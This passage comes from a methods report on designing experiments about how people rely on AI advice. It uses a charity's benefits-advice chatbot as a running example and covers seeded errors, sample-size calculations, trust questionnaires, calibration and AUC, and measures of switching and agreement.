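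Human-alone scores also help show whether AI assistance harms people's accuracy on questions the AI gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one kind of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance. But following bad advice should have made people less accurate than those working without AI, and on average assisted people were not less accurate, so the evidence of harm is weak.

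The arm with the usual tool is the hardest to define because search results now include AI summaries. The charity can allow these summaries if it wants to know whether its chatbot improves on what volunteers already do, but researchers testing language models in general would have to block them. Either way, the researchers should log which tools people opened.

Letting each volunteer use the chatbot on a random selection of questions and work without it on the rest makes everyone their own control, but using the chatbot can change how they work without it. A volunteer may learn from its explanations or stop thinking hard, and her unassisted answers then no longer represent those of someone who has never used it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models this by letting a judge's responsiveness to advice depend on how the experiment assigns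 it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

Randomising people instead of questions removes this bias, but an average over the whole study still combines two effects. Wang and Baiocchi call the effect of getting assistance for the first time "immediate" and the further change from having had it all along "habituation". The total effect is their sum, so if volunteers gain 8 points on first use and lose 5 as they grow careless, the total is a gain of 3, which makes a good tool used badly look weak. To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, some never, and some from a later date, and taking it away from others partway through.

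### When to show the advice

In the judge-advisor design, the participant (the judge) gives an initial answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. To prove they had read it, they had to select the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they predicted again and gave a new confidence rating.

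Participants' initial answers show whether they changed their minds or already agreed with the AI, which matters most when the AI is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that users who accept everything an accurate system suggests will perform well even though they are merely complying with it. Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, because when the two agree there is nothing to choose between.

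The simplest alternative is to show the advice together with the question, as many products do. This design measures how often people give the AI's answer, but not what each person would have answered without it. Adding a separate human-alone arm shows how often people give that answer unaided, which allows an estimate of the advice's average effect. If 30% of volunteers give a particular wrong answer unaided, and 55% give it when the chatbot suggests it, the suggestion accounts for about 25 percentage points.

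A third option is to let participants consult the AI when and how they like. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept advice, and one condition hid the AI's suggestion until the participant asked for it. In a chatbot study, participants also write the questions. Only this design can reveal the losses when users leave out important facts, such as a caller's savings. It also shows whether people seek help on the questions where they need it.

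Letting volunteers talk freely with the chatbot gives the researcher less control, because two volunteers with the same caller may receive different advice. Comparing volunteers who consulted the chatbot with those who didn't is also misleading, as people may ask for help mostly with difficult questions. The fair comparison is between everyone who had access to the chatbot, whether or not they used it, and everyone who had no access. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording follow-up questions, clicks on sources and how much of the AI's text people adopt, because there may be no single moment when a person accepts the advice.

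### What an initial answer does to behaviour

Asking participants for an initial answer before showing them advice may change how they respond to the advice. Bo and colleagues asked paid online workers for an initial answer to get them interested in the task, and argue that showing advice immediately can make overreliance "artificially high". They did not test this, and studies that compared asking first with showing advice immediately have produced conflicting results.

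Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists relied less on an AI when they made their own diagnosis first. The 8 who did so changed their answers on only 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with the AI. On the findings with the most dependable answer key, the 11 who saw the AI's output at once were more accurate than the other group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Seeing the output at once therefore moved their answers towards the AI's in both cases. However, the groups were very small, and the difference on flagged findings met only a lenient standard of significance.

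Spillner and colleagues found the opposite with 298 online participants. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting wrong advice. If half of the other group accepted it, about 61% of this group would. When the AI contradicted their initial answer, they switched 34.7% of the time, far more often than the radiologists did.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier work in which answering before seeing the AI's output reduced overreliance, but also mentions a study in which the order made no significant difference to accuracy. Differences in expertise could plausibly explain the disagreement. A radiologist who has committed to a diagnosis has good reason to keep it, while a layperson who has struggled with a table of grades may realise how unsure she is. But the studies also differed in task, software and incentives, and none varied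 expertise alone.

The charity should therefore present advice in the study as the real software will present it. If it also wants to see people change their minds, it can ask a random half of the chatbot arm for initial answers and check whether the two halves' final answers differ. Guo and colleagues describe another layout, in which participants answer all 20 cases alone and then again with the AI. This prevents the advice from affecting the initial answers, but the session is longer and people may remember their earlier choices.

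### Seeded errors

Good models make too few mistakes for a short study. If the charity's chatbot is wrong on 2% of questions, a volunteer must work through 500 questions to see about 10 wrong answers from it. Researchers therefore insert errors deliberately, usually by replacing the live model with a script.

A live model makes real errors and gives real explanations, but participants see different errors and many see none. A script gives every participant the same advice but is somewhat less realistic. Spillner and colleagues used a script because ordinary machine-learning models were over 95% accurate on their data, well above the human participants. They picked 15 students at random and had the "AI" misjudge four of them, also chosen at random. As they acknowledge, participants could not learn about any systematic weakness from the explanations, because the errors were random. A real model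 might fail mainly on mature students, for example, and an attentive user could learn to be wary of those cases.

A compromise is to run the real model on a large bank of questions in advance, keep its mistakes and replay them to participants. This preserves the kinds of mistakes the model makes and the tone it makes them in. If real mistakes are too scarce, the researchers can ask the model to argue for a wrong answer, since Bo and colleagues obtained both correct and incorrect advice from GPT-4o. But an argument the model was asked to make may be more or less convincing than a mistake it makes by itself, so the charity should compare the two in a pilot.

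*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much frequent errors reduce reliance. Its 577 participants each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. A random price decided whether they could buy, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

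Participants thus noticed the error rate and relied less on the tool when it was higher, but they adjusted much less than the error rates warranted. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, but they wrote their own prompts and may have expected a different success rate. A study with an unnaturally high error rate will therefore probably understate overreliance on a system that is usually right, though perhaps by less than one might fear.

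Bo and colleagues gave right and wrong advice about equally often, which yields plenty of data on both and suits a comparison between two interface designs. That split would be poor for estimating how often users of a 98% accurate chatbot accept its mistakes. For that, the charity should keep errors as rare as is practical and recruit more volunteers. It could also run a second group with a higher error rate to see how much the rate matters. Early mistakes can make people sceptical of later advice, as Wang and Baiocchi note from earlier work, so each participant should get the right and wrong answers in a different random order.

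Seeded errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. A volunteer can see at a glance that a benefit payment of £9,000 a week is wrong, but would have to open the handbook to find that an age limit is out of date. In a pilot, the charity can tell a few volunteers that an answer contains a mistake and give them the handbook. If they still can't find the mistake, missing it in the study wouldn't show that a volunteer was careless. A mistake that everyone finds without opening the handbook is too obvious to show whether volunteers check answers against it.

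Users do not necessarily hold an AI's mistakes on easy questions against it. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Payment, stakes and false advice

An online participant who receives a flat fee has little reason to check anything. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone £3 and list the imaginary stakes as a limitation. Bo and colleagues paid $1.28 plus up to $0.26 for correct answers. Participants could earn the bonus on both the initial and the final answer, which discouraged them from entering an arbitrary first answer and waiting for the advice. But the average bonus was only 7 cents, which hardly recreates the worry of giving a caller wrong information.

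The bonus also determines which choices are sensible, so Guo and colleagues treat the scoring rule as part of the task. If telling a caller to ignore an eviction notice is far worse than making an unnecessary referral, the bonus should penalise it more. Otherwise, volunteers who make the best choice under the study's rules may look reckless by the advice line's standards. Time limits need the same care. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, people's estimates moved further towards the AI's advice under time pressure. If callers normally wait on the line, volunteers with unlimited time will probably seem less swayed by the AI than they are at work.

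Seeding errors means giving people false information, which they may remember. The charity should use researchers as callers so that no real caller acts on a seeded error. The consent form can say that the chatbot may be wrong without saying when. This warning may still make volunteers more alert, so volunteers in every arm that uses the chatbot should see it.

After the session, the researchers should debrief participants by listing each false answer they saw, with the correction and its source. Spillner and colleagues told people only how many questions they got right, which is enough when the task is guessing the outcomes of anonymous students but would not be for benefits or medicine, where a volunteer might repeat the error to a caller next week. People who leave early need the corrections as well, so the researchers must have a way to contact them. The researchers should get an ethics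 committee to approve these plans before recruiting anyone.

### Preregistration, dropout and hidden chatbots

Preregistration means publishing the predictions, main outcome, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. Anthis and colleagues had registered the prediction that errors on easy tasks would reduce bids more than errors on harder ones, and reported that it failed. They also found that task difficulty had a statistically significant effect on questionnaire answers about how useful participants expected AI to be, and hints of an effect among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Without the registered plan, either result could easily have been presented as the main finding.

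Dropout can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. Fogliato and colleagues selected 24 radiologists, of whom 19 took part, 11 in one arm and 8 in the other. Dropout does the most damage when one arm is more tiring than the other. Spillner and colleagues' participants took 16.4 minutes on average when they had to answer first and 13.8 when they did not. If a longer version of the study had driven impatient people out of the answer-first arm, answering first would have seemed to make people more careful than it really did. Researchers should report how many people started and finished in each arm, and analyze everyone whose answers they have. Removing people who fail attention checks can have the same effect as dropout if the checks are easier to fail in one arm.

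If a participant in the human-alone arm opens a chatbot in another window, the control group's score rises and the tested system looks less useful. A participant in the chatbot arm may check the model's answer with another model, which the log won't record. Anthis and colleagues blocked pasting and monitored time and clicks. Bo and colleagues reworded a question so that a search engine wouldn't find it, and took their own photographs of jars, which they said made outside help "impossible". That is no longer a safe assumption, because a participant can photograph the screen and send the picture to a chatbot.

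The surest way to check whether participants are using a second chatbot is to supervise some of them and see whether they score lower than those working at home. Asking participants afterwards, with a promise that they will be paid whatever they say, will identify some of those who used one. Paying for accuracy gives participants more reason to use a second chatbot, since it may raise their bonus.

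### How many participants

Suppose that volunteers follow the chatbot's wrong advice 60% of the time, and that the charity hopes a warning label will reduce this to 50%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the study's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the label does nothing (the significance level). If every answer were independent, the number of wrong-advice trials per arm would be

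n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance in the two arms. The formula divides by the square of the difference to be detected, so finding a fall of 5 points instead of 10 would take about four times as many trials.

But answers from the same person are not independent, because a trusting volunteer will tend to follow wrong advice every time. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. At 0, ten answers from one volunteer are worth as much as one answer from each of ten volunteers, and at 1 they are worth only a single answer. With m wrong-advice trials per person, the required number of trials grows by the design effect:

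design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 10 trials per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The charity therefore needs 385 × 2.8 = 1,078 trials per arm, or 108 people per arm. If one item in five is wrong, each person must answer 50 items to see 10 wrong ones. The table shows the results for more or fewer trials per person.

| Wrong-advice trials per person | Items per person | Design effect | People per arm | Total answers per arm |
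|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 385 | 1,925 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.8 | 139 | 3,475 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.8 | 108 | 5,400 |
| 20 | 100 | 4.8 | 93 | 9,300 |

Lengthening the sessions soon brings diminishing returns. Going from 10 wrong-advice trials to 20 doubles each participant's work but reduces the required sample by only 15 people per arm, and no number of questions would reduce it below 77 per arm. For the charity, 139 volunteers per arm answering 25 items each may be easier to arrange than 108 answering 50, and they will be less tired.

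The charity should run a pilot to check the assumed correlation of 0.2. With 10 trials per person, the study would need 74 people per arm if the correlation were 0.1 and 178 if it were 0.4. If the charity expects a fifth of participants to drop out, it should recruit 135 per arm to finish with 108.

A study that counts only changes of mind needs more items, because it can't use trials where the volunteer's initial answer already matches the wrong advice. On yes-or-no questions, a volunteer who is right two-thirds of the time will start out agreeing with about a third of the wrong advice, so getting 10 usable trials from that person takes about 15 items with wrong advice.

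Clustering, where each participant contributes many observations, can make a small study look much larger than it is. In one study, the 8 radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's output assessed 10,560 findings between them. Fogliato and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole participants when they estimated uncertainty. They had calculated beforehand that the study would have about 60% power to detect a 1-percentage-point difference in agreement with the AI.

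Answers also cluster by question, which the formula above ignores. All of Spillner and colleagues' participants saw the same four errors, so one unusually persuasive error would have supplied a quarter of the evidence on overreliance. Their statistical model accounted for differences in how trusting people were and how hard the cases were, but recruiting more people could not have shown how participants would respond to a fifth error. The charity should write a large bank of errors and give each volunteer a different selection.

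### Common faults and how they show

| Design fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The AI is far better than the participants at the task | People who accept every suggestion get the highest scores |
| The answer key is wrong | The most experienced participants agree with one another and disagree with the key |
| Nearly all the correct answers are "no" | Someone who answered "no" every time would score about as well as the participants |
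| Participants don't try on the initial answer | Initial answers arrive within seconds and are hardly better than guesses |
| Errors are too frequent | Participants accept less and less right advice as the session goes on |
| Errors are too obvious | Almost everyone rejects the wrong advice without opening a source |
| The same people work with and without the AI | Unassisted answers differ between people who had the AI earlier and people who did not |
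| One arm loses more people than another | The arms were similar in experience at the start but differ among those who finish |
| Participants secretly use another chatbot | People at home do much better than supervised people, and their written answers share unusual phrases |
| The analysis treats each answer as independent | The confidence interval widens sharply when the analyst resamples whole participants |
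| The study has too few different errors | The result changes when the analyst removes a single question |

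## Measuring whether trust matches accuracy

The charity has to choose what to ask volunteers about the chatbot. It could use a questionnaire to ask how much they trust the chatbot in general, as most researchers do. Or it could show them individual answers, ask how likely each one is to be right, and compare their estimates with the chatbot's accuracy.

### What trust questionnaires ask

The most popular trust questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive. Jian and colleagues found that people who agreed with one set tended to reject the other, and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. Evaluators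 who accept this reverse the ratings of the distrust statements, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether trust and distrust in AI form a single dimension. Their 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated the AI on the scale. A single-dimension statistical model fitted the ratings poorly, while one that treated trust and distrust as separate dimensions fitted acceptably.

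A combined score can make mixed feelings look like no opinion. Suppose a volunteer gives every trust statement a 6 because the chatbot is usually right, and every distrust statement a 6 because she once saw it invent a benefit. Her combined score is 4.3, close to the 4.0 of a colleague who has no opinion and marks the midpoint for every statement. Reporting separate averages for trust and distrust shows the difference between them.

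Validating a scale means testing whether it measures what it is supposed to. Ratings of statements about the same attitude should rise and fall together, the number of dimensions in the responses should match the scoring, and people should give higher scores to more trustworthy systems. A reworded scale may no longer meet these criteria. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify a validated trust questionnaire, for example by changing "the system" to "the artificial intelligence", and they note that researchers rarely test the new version.

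Shorter scales suit studies that measure trust several times in one session. In Rejc's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (2026), participants rated six statements about a system's reliability and their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They also completed the Trust-in-LLMs Index, which separates a person's view of the model's competence from their emotional response to it.

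Researchers usually report how well the statements hang together as Cronbach's alpha. For k statements,

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Alpha approaches 1 when people who rate one statement highly also rate the others highly, and by convention 0.7 is acceptable. On the six-statement scale, it was 0.57 before participants had used the assistant for a task, 0.80 after the first task and 0.89 after the second. Participants may not have had a settled opinion of the assistant before using it, which would make the "before" score an unreliable baseline. A high alpha doesn't make a scale valid, however, because six rewordings of the same irrelevant question would also score close to 1.

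Even a well validated scale can't show by itself whether trust is justified. An average of 5.5 out of 7 might be too high for a chatbot that is right 60% of the time and too low for one that is right 99% of the time. Knowing the chatbot's accuracy isn't quite enough either, because a score of 5.5 doesn't correspond to any percentage. But a questionnaire can show whether trust changes with accuracy. The charity could randomly assign volunteers to a version of the chatbot that is right 95% of the time or one that is right 70% of the time. If both groups report the same trust, their trust has poor resolution, whether the score is high or low.

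### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Rejc compared people's answers to both questionnaires with what they did. Eighteen participants wore an augmented-reality headset while they mixed coloured water on a laboratory rig. A language-model assistant gave them instructions, and the headset also displayed a manual that was always correct. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions at 3 of the 16 steps. Eleven participants followed at least one wrong instruction.

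People who reported more trust on the six-statement scale after that task had followed more of the wrong instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.59. For the Trust-in-LLMs Index, the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who used only one questionnaire would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. The index had an alpha of 0.58 after that task, so noise may explain part of the difference between the correlations.

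The correlation of 0.59 is weak evidence that trust leads to overreliance, because participants rated their trust after they had encountered the errors. Before the task, average trust was 3.14 among those who later followed a wrong instruction and 2.98 among the others. Afterwards, the averages were 2.92 and 2.17. Most of the difference therefore appeared during the task, which is consistent with people losing trust when they spotted the mistakes. The study is too small to confirm this, and the difference between the two groups' changes in trust was not statistically significant. To test whether trust predicts behaviour, researchers need to measure trust before the task.

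Eye tracking provided a third measure. Over the three tasks, participants who reported more trust looked longer at the assistant's chat window (a correlation of 0.33) and tended to look less at the manual. Rejc interprets time spent on the manual as a sign of verification. The p-value reported for the chat-window correlation, 0.015, is what 54 independent observations would give, but the data came from 18 people measured three times each. With 18 independent observations, the correlation would not be significant. In the first task, the only one with wrong instructions, the time people spent looking at either display was almost unrelated to how many wrong instructions they followed.

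These results, and the 1993 experiment in which people with high "complacency" scores caught more failures, give little reason to use a questionnaire instead of a record of behaviour. A questionnaire is still useful for finding out what people believe about a system, which may affect whether they choose to use it.

### Asking how likely each answer is to be right

To compare trust with accuracy, the charity can show volunteers a series of chatbot answers and ask for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each is right. The wording needs care because people understand "confidence" in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI about labels that displayed a chatbot's confidence. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the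 share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and several switched between meanings during the interview.

The question "How much do you trust this answer?" has a similar problem. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) describes a survey respondent who reported trusting ChatGPT's information 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, and 70–80% when the information had to be correct. The chatbot doesn't become less accurate when the stakes rise, so those percentages must include something besides the chance of an error. A clearer question for the charity would be "Out of 100 answers like this one, how many would you expect to be right?" The charity should also ask separately how sure volunteers are of their own final answers, since a volunteer can doubt the chatbot and be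 certain of her own correction.

If the charity pays for good estimates, its payment rule should reward volunteers most for stating the probabilities they believe. Let c be the stated probability, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A volunteer who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right minimizes her expected penalty by saying 70% if the penalty is (c − a)², but by saying 100% if it is |c − a|.

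### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a volunteer rates 100 answers. She gives 60 of them a 90% chance of being right, and 45 of those are right. She gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 22 of those are right.

Mean overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy:

mean overconfidence = mean of c − share of answers that are right

Her average confidence is (60 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.60) ÷ 100 = 78%. The chatbot was right on 67 of the 100 answers, so she is overconfident by 11 percentage points. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

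This average can hide errors that cancel out. A volunteer who is 20 points too confident about half the answers and 20 points too doubtful about the rest would score zero. Expected calibration error avoids this by grouping answers with similar confidence into bins and measuring the size of the mismatch in each one, whichever direction it goes:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

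The volunteer used only two levels of confidence, so there are two bins. She was right on 75% of the answers she gave with 90% confidence, a mismatch of 0.15, and on 55% of those she gave with 60% confidence, a mismatch of 0.05. Weighting each mismatch by its bin's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. This equals her mean overconfidence because she was too confident at both levels.

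Researchers use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones, which neither figure shows. Each point on the curve corresponds to a confidence cut-off, with every answer rated at or above it accepted. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cut-off moves. With a cut-off of 90%, the volunteer accepts 45 of the 67 right answers (67%) and 15 of the 33 wrong ones (45%). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

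AUC = (pairs where the right answer has the higher rating + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

There are 67 × 33 = 2,211 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 45 × 18 = 810 of them, and the ratings are tied in 45 × 15 + 22 × 18 = 1,071. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (810 + 535.5) ÷ 2,211, or about 0.61. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

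How ties are scored matters when people use only a few round numbers. Some published versions of the formula give ties no credit, which would put this volunteer at 0.37. They would also give 0 to someone who rated every answer the same, although that person is performing at chance level.

If the volunteer learned that she was overconfident and lowered every rating by 11 points, her average rating would be exactly right. Her calibration error would fall to about 0.05, but her discrimination would not change, because her ratings would stay in the same order. The table compares different ways of rating the same 100 answers.

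| Ratings | Mean overconfidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 | 11 points | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| The same, lowered by 11 points | 0 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 67% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% for each right answer, 50% for each wrong one | −10 points | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The person in the last row has terrible calibration but could find every error. If the charity has time to check only 40 answers and picks the ones the original volunteer doubted most, it will find 18 of the 33 errors, compared with about 13 if it picks at random. Discrimination is the more useful measure for deciding which answers to check. Calibration matters more for deciding whether to use the chatbot at all, or how much time to set aside for checking.

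Both measures are noisy for individuals. If a perfectly calibrated person rates only ten answers, all at 70%, chance will produce a calibration error of 0.11 on average, as large as the overconfident volunteer's. Her AUC of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.71, even after 100 ratings. Without seeded errors, a chatbot that is 98% accurate would make far too few mistakes to measure discrimination in one person.

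### What users infer from a model's explanations

The best-known experiment of this kind compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used multiple-choice questions from MMLU with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions with a small version of GPT-4o. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

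The researchers took a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words of its reply. For multiple choice, they used the probability of the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table shows the results for ordinary explanations, which 122 people rated.

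| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, participants | AUC, model | AUC, participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants were worse calibrated than the models, mostly because they were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. Expertise made little difference. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.60 among people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly and 0.58 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

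Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations shown to another 179 people. With GPT-3.5, for example, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version, and a statistical comparison favoured no difference. Both figures are low partly because the researchers made the model sound sure or unsure regardless of its actual confidence.

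The trivia experiment probably exaggerates overconfidence because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of the model's confidence, which overrepresented difficult ones. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew its usual accuracy and said 85% every time would have looked 22 points overconfident. The selection of questions explains less of the result for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 55%, and almost none of it for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about 50% on both sets.

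Judging the model's answers more accurately did not help participants answer more questions correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. In a simulation where the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence, participants' calibration and discrimination improved, but their accuracy on the questions did not. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to choose a better one. Outside the experiment they could have looked up the answer, so the result may understate how useful good discrimination is.

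### Evidence from newer studies

The evidence here includes no close repetition of this experiment with 2026 models, but two recent papers bear on parts of it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUC values for how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, which average about 0.71. In its simulation at that level, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold its least certain answers, including 52% of its right ones, before only 5% of the answers it still gives are wrong. So even a user who could read a model's confidence perfectly would have only a moderately good guide to its errors. To do much better, users need their own knowledge or another source.

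Warren and colleagues tested how displays of confidence and sources change people's opinions of a chatbot's responses, in an experiment with 5,151 participants. Each participant saw a response about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with one of several indicators or none, and rated its accuracy and their trust. They rated it again after learning whether it was right. The indicators had a small effect on the first ratings, but the effect disappeared in the second. This supports the finding that presentation affects judgements of accuracy. However, the experiment did not compare those judgements with a model's internal confidence, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two narrowed.

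Average overconfidence may well shrink as models improve, even if people get no better at judging them. A person who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right is 35 points overconfident about a model that is right 55% of the time and perfectly calibrated for one that is right 90% of the time. Her AUC is 0.5 in both cases, because she rates right and wrong answers the same. An evaluator should therefore measure calibration again whenever the model changes, and not treat better calibration as evidence that users have learned anything.

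### How trust changes during a study

In Rejc's experiment, average trust fell from 3.08 before the first task to 2.63 after it, on the scale of 1 to 5. It then stayed low, although the assistant made no mistakes in the remaining two tasks. At the end, people who had followed a wrong instruction averaged 2.86 and the others 2.17. The assistant was right on 47 of the session's 50 steps.

The thesis compares these participants with 18 people who had used an accurate version of the assistant in an earlier study. After the first task, the earlier group's trust averaged 3.51, 0.88 points higher. But that group had also started 0.40 points higher, at 3.48, so the errors can account for only about half of the gap. The groups also took part in different months, and one filled in the questionnaires on a screen while the other used paper.

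Participants lost trust after early errors, but these results don't establish that early errors do more damage than late ones, because everyone did the tasks in the same order and no one saw the errors in the last task instead of the first. The charity could test this by randomly assigning people to see the same seeded errors near the start or near the end, then comparing the two groups' trust after the final question. It should also give both groups some correct answers after their last error, to see whether trust recovers.

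Outside the laboratory, many people say errors have not affected their trust. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements by language models. Of those who used such models, 49% reported that their trust had not changed, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Respondents' recollections can differ from how they felt at the time. Only 68% were sure they had come across such an error, so some of the others may have had no error to react to.

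The survey may also have changed the attitudes it was measuring. It included an example of a false answer, and the researchers think some respondents lost trust after seeing it. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

A questionnaire without examples could have a milder effect of the same kind. Asking volunteers to rate whether a chatbot is deceptive may suggest to them that it might be, and asking them to estimate the chance of an error in every answer may make them more careful than they would be at work. But people who remember their last rating may repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. The evidence here doesn't show how large any of these effects are.

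The charity can test whether asking about trust repeatedly affects volunteers by asking a random half of them after every block of questions and the other half only at the end. If the halves differ in final trust, or in how often they accept wrong answers, the repeated questions probably had an effect. The charity can limit the burden of probability ratings by requesting them for a random fifth of the answers, without telling volunteers in advance which ones. Volunteers should not learn the correct answers until they have given all their ratings, unless the charity wants to study how they learn from feedback. In that case, it should calculate calibration separately for early and late answers, because an average over the session would mix volunteers' beliefs from before and after the feedback.

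## Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Volunteers' beliefs about the chatbot don't show how they use its answers, so the charity can measure this by comparing each volunteer's initial answer, the chatbot's advice and her final answer. Suppose a volunteer answers 200 yes-or-no questions about benefits this way, with the results below.

| Initial answer and advice | Questions | What she does | Right final answers |
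|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 100 | Keeps her answer | 100 |
| Only the volunteer right | 20 | Keeps her answer on 8, switches on 12 | 8 |
| Only the chatbot right | 60 | Switches on 45, keeps her answer on 15 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

The volunteer alone was right on 60% of the questions, the chatbot alone on 80%, and the two together on 76.5%. If she had picked the right answer every time their answers differed, she would have scored 90%. The chatbot helped her, but she would have scored higher by copying all its answers.

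### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement:

agreement = final answers that match the advice ÷ all questions = 177 ÷ 200 = 88.5%

Researchers can calculate agreement even when participants see the advice immediately and give no initial answer. But in 120 of the 177 cases where the volunteer's final answer matched the chatbot's, she had chosen that answer before seeing the chatbot's.

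This problem remains when evaluators count agreement with right and wrong advice separately. Her final answers match the chatbot's on 32 of the 40 questions it got wrong, so an evaluator might report that she accepted 80% of its errors. But she had already made the same error on 20 of those questions before seeing the advice, so the advice caused only 12 of her errors. The other 20 still matter to the callers who get wrong answers, but removing the chatbot would not have prevented them.

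The switch fraction leaves out questions where the two agreed from the start:

switch fraction = switches to the advice ÷ questions where the initial answer differed from it = 57 ÷ 80 = 71%

This shows how often the advice changed her mind, but not whether the changes improved her answers. She would have scored 88.5% if all 57 switches had been on questions where the chatbot was right, but 68.5% if she had switched on all 20 questions where it was wrong and 37 where it was right.

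For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − initial answer| ÷ |advice − initial answer|

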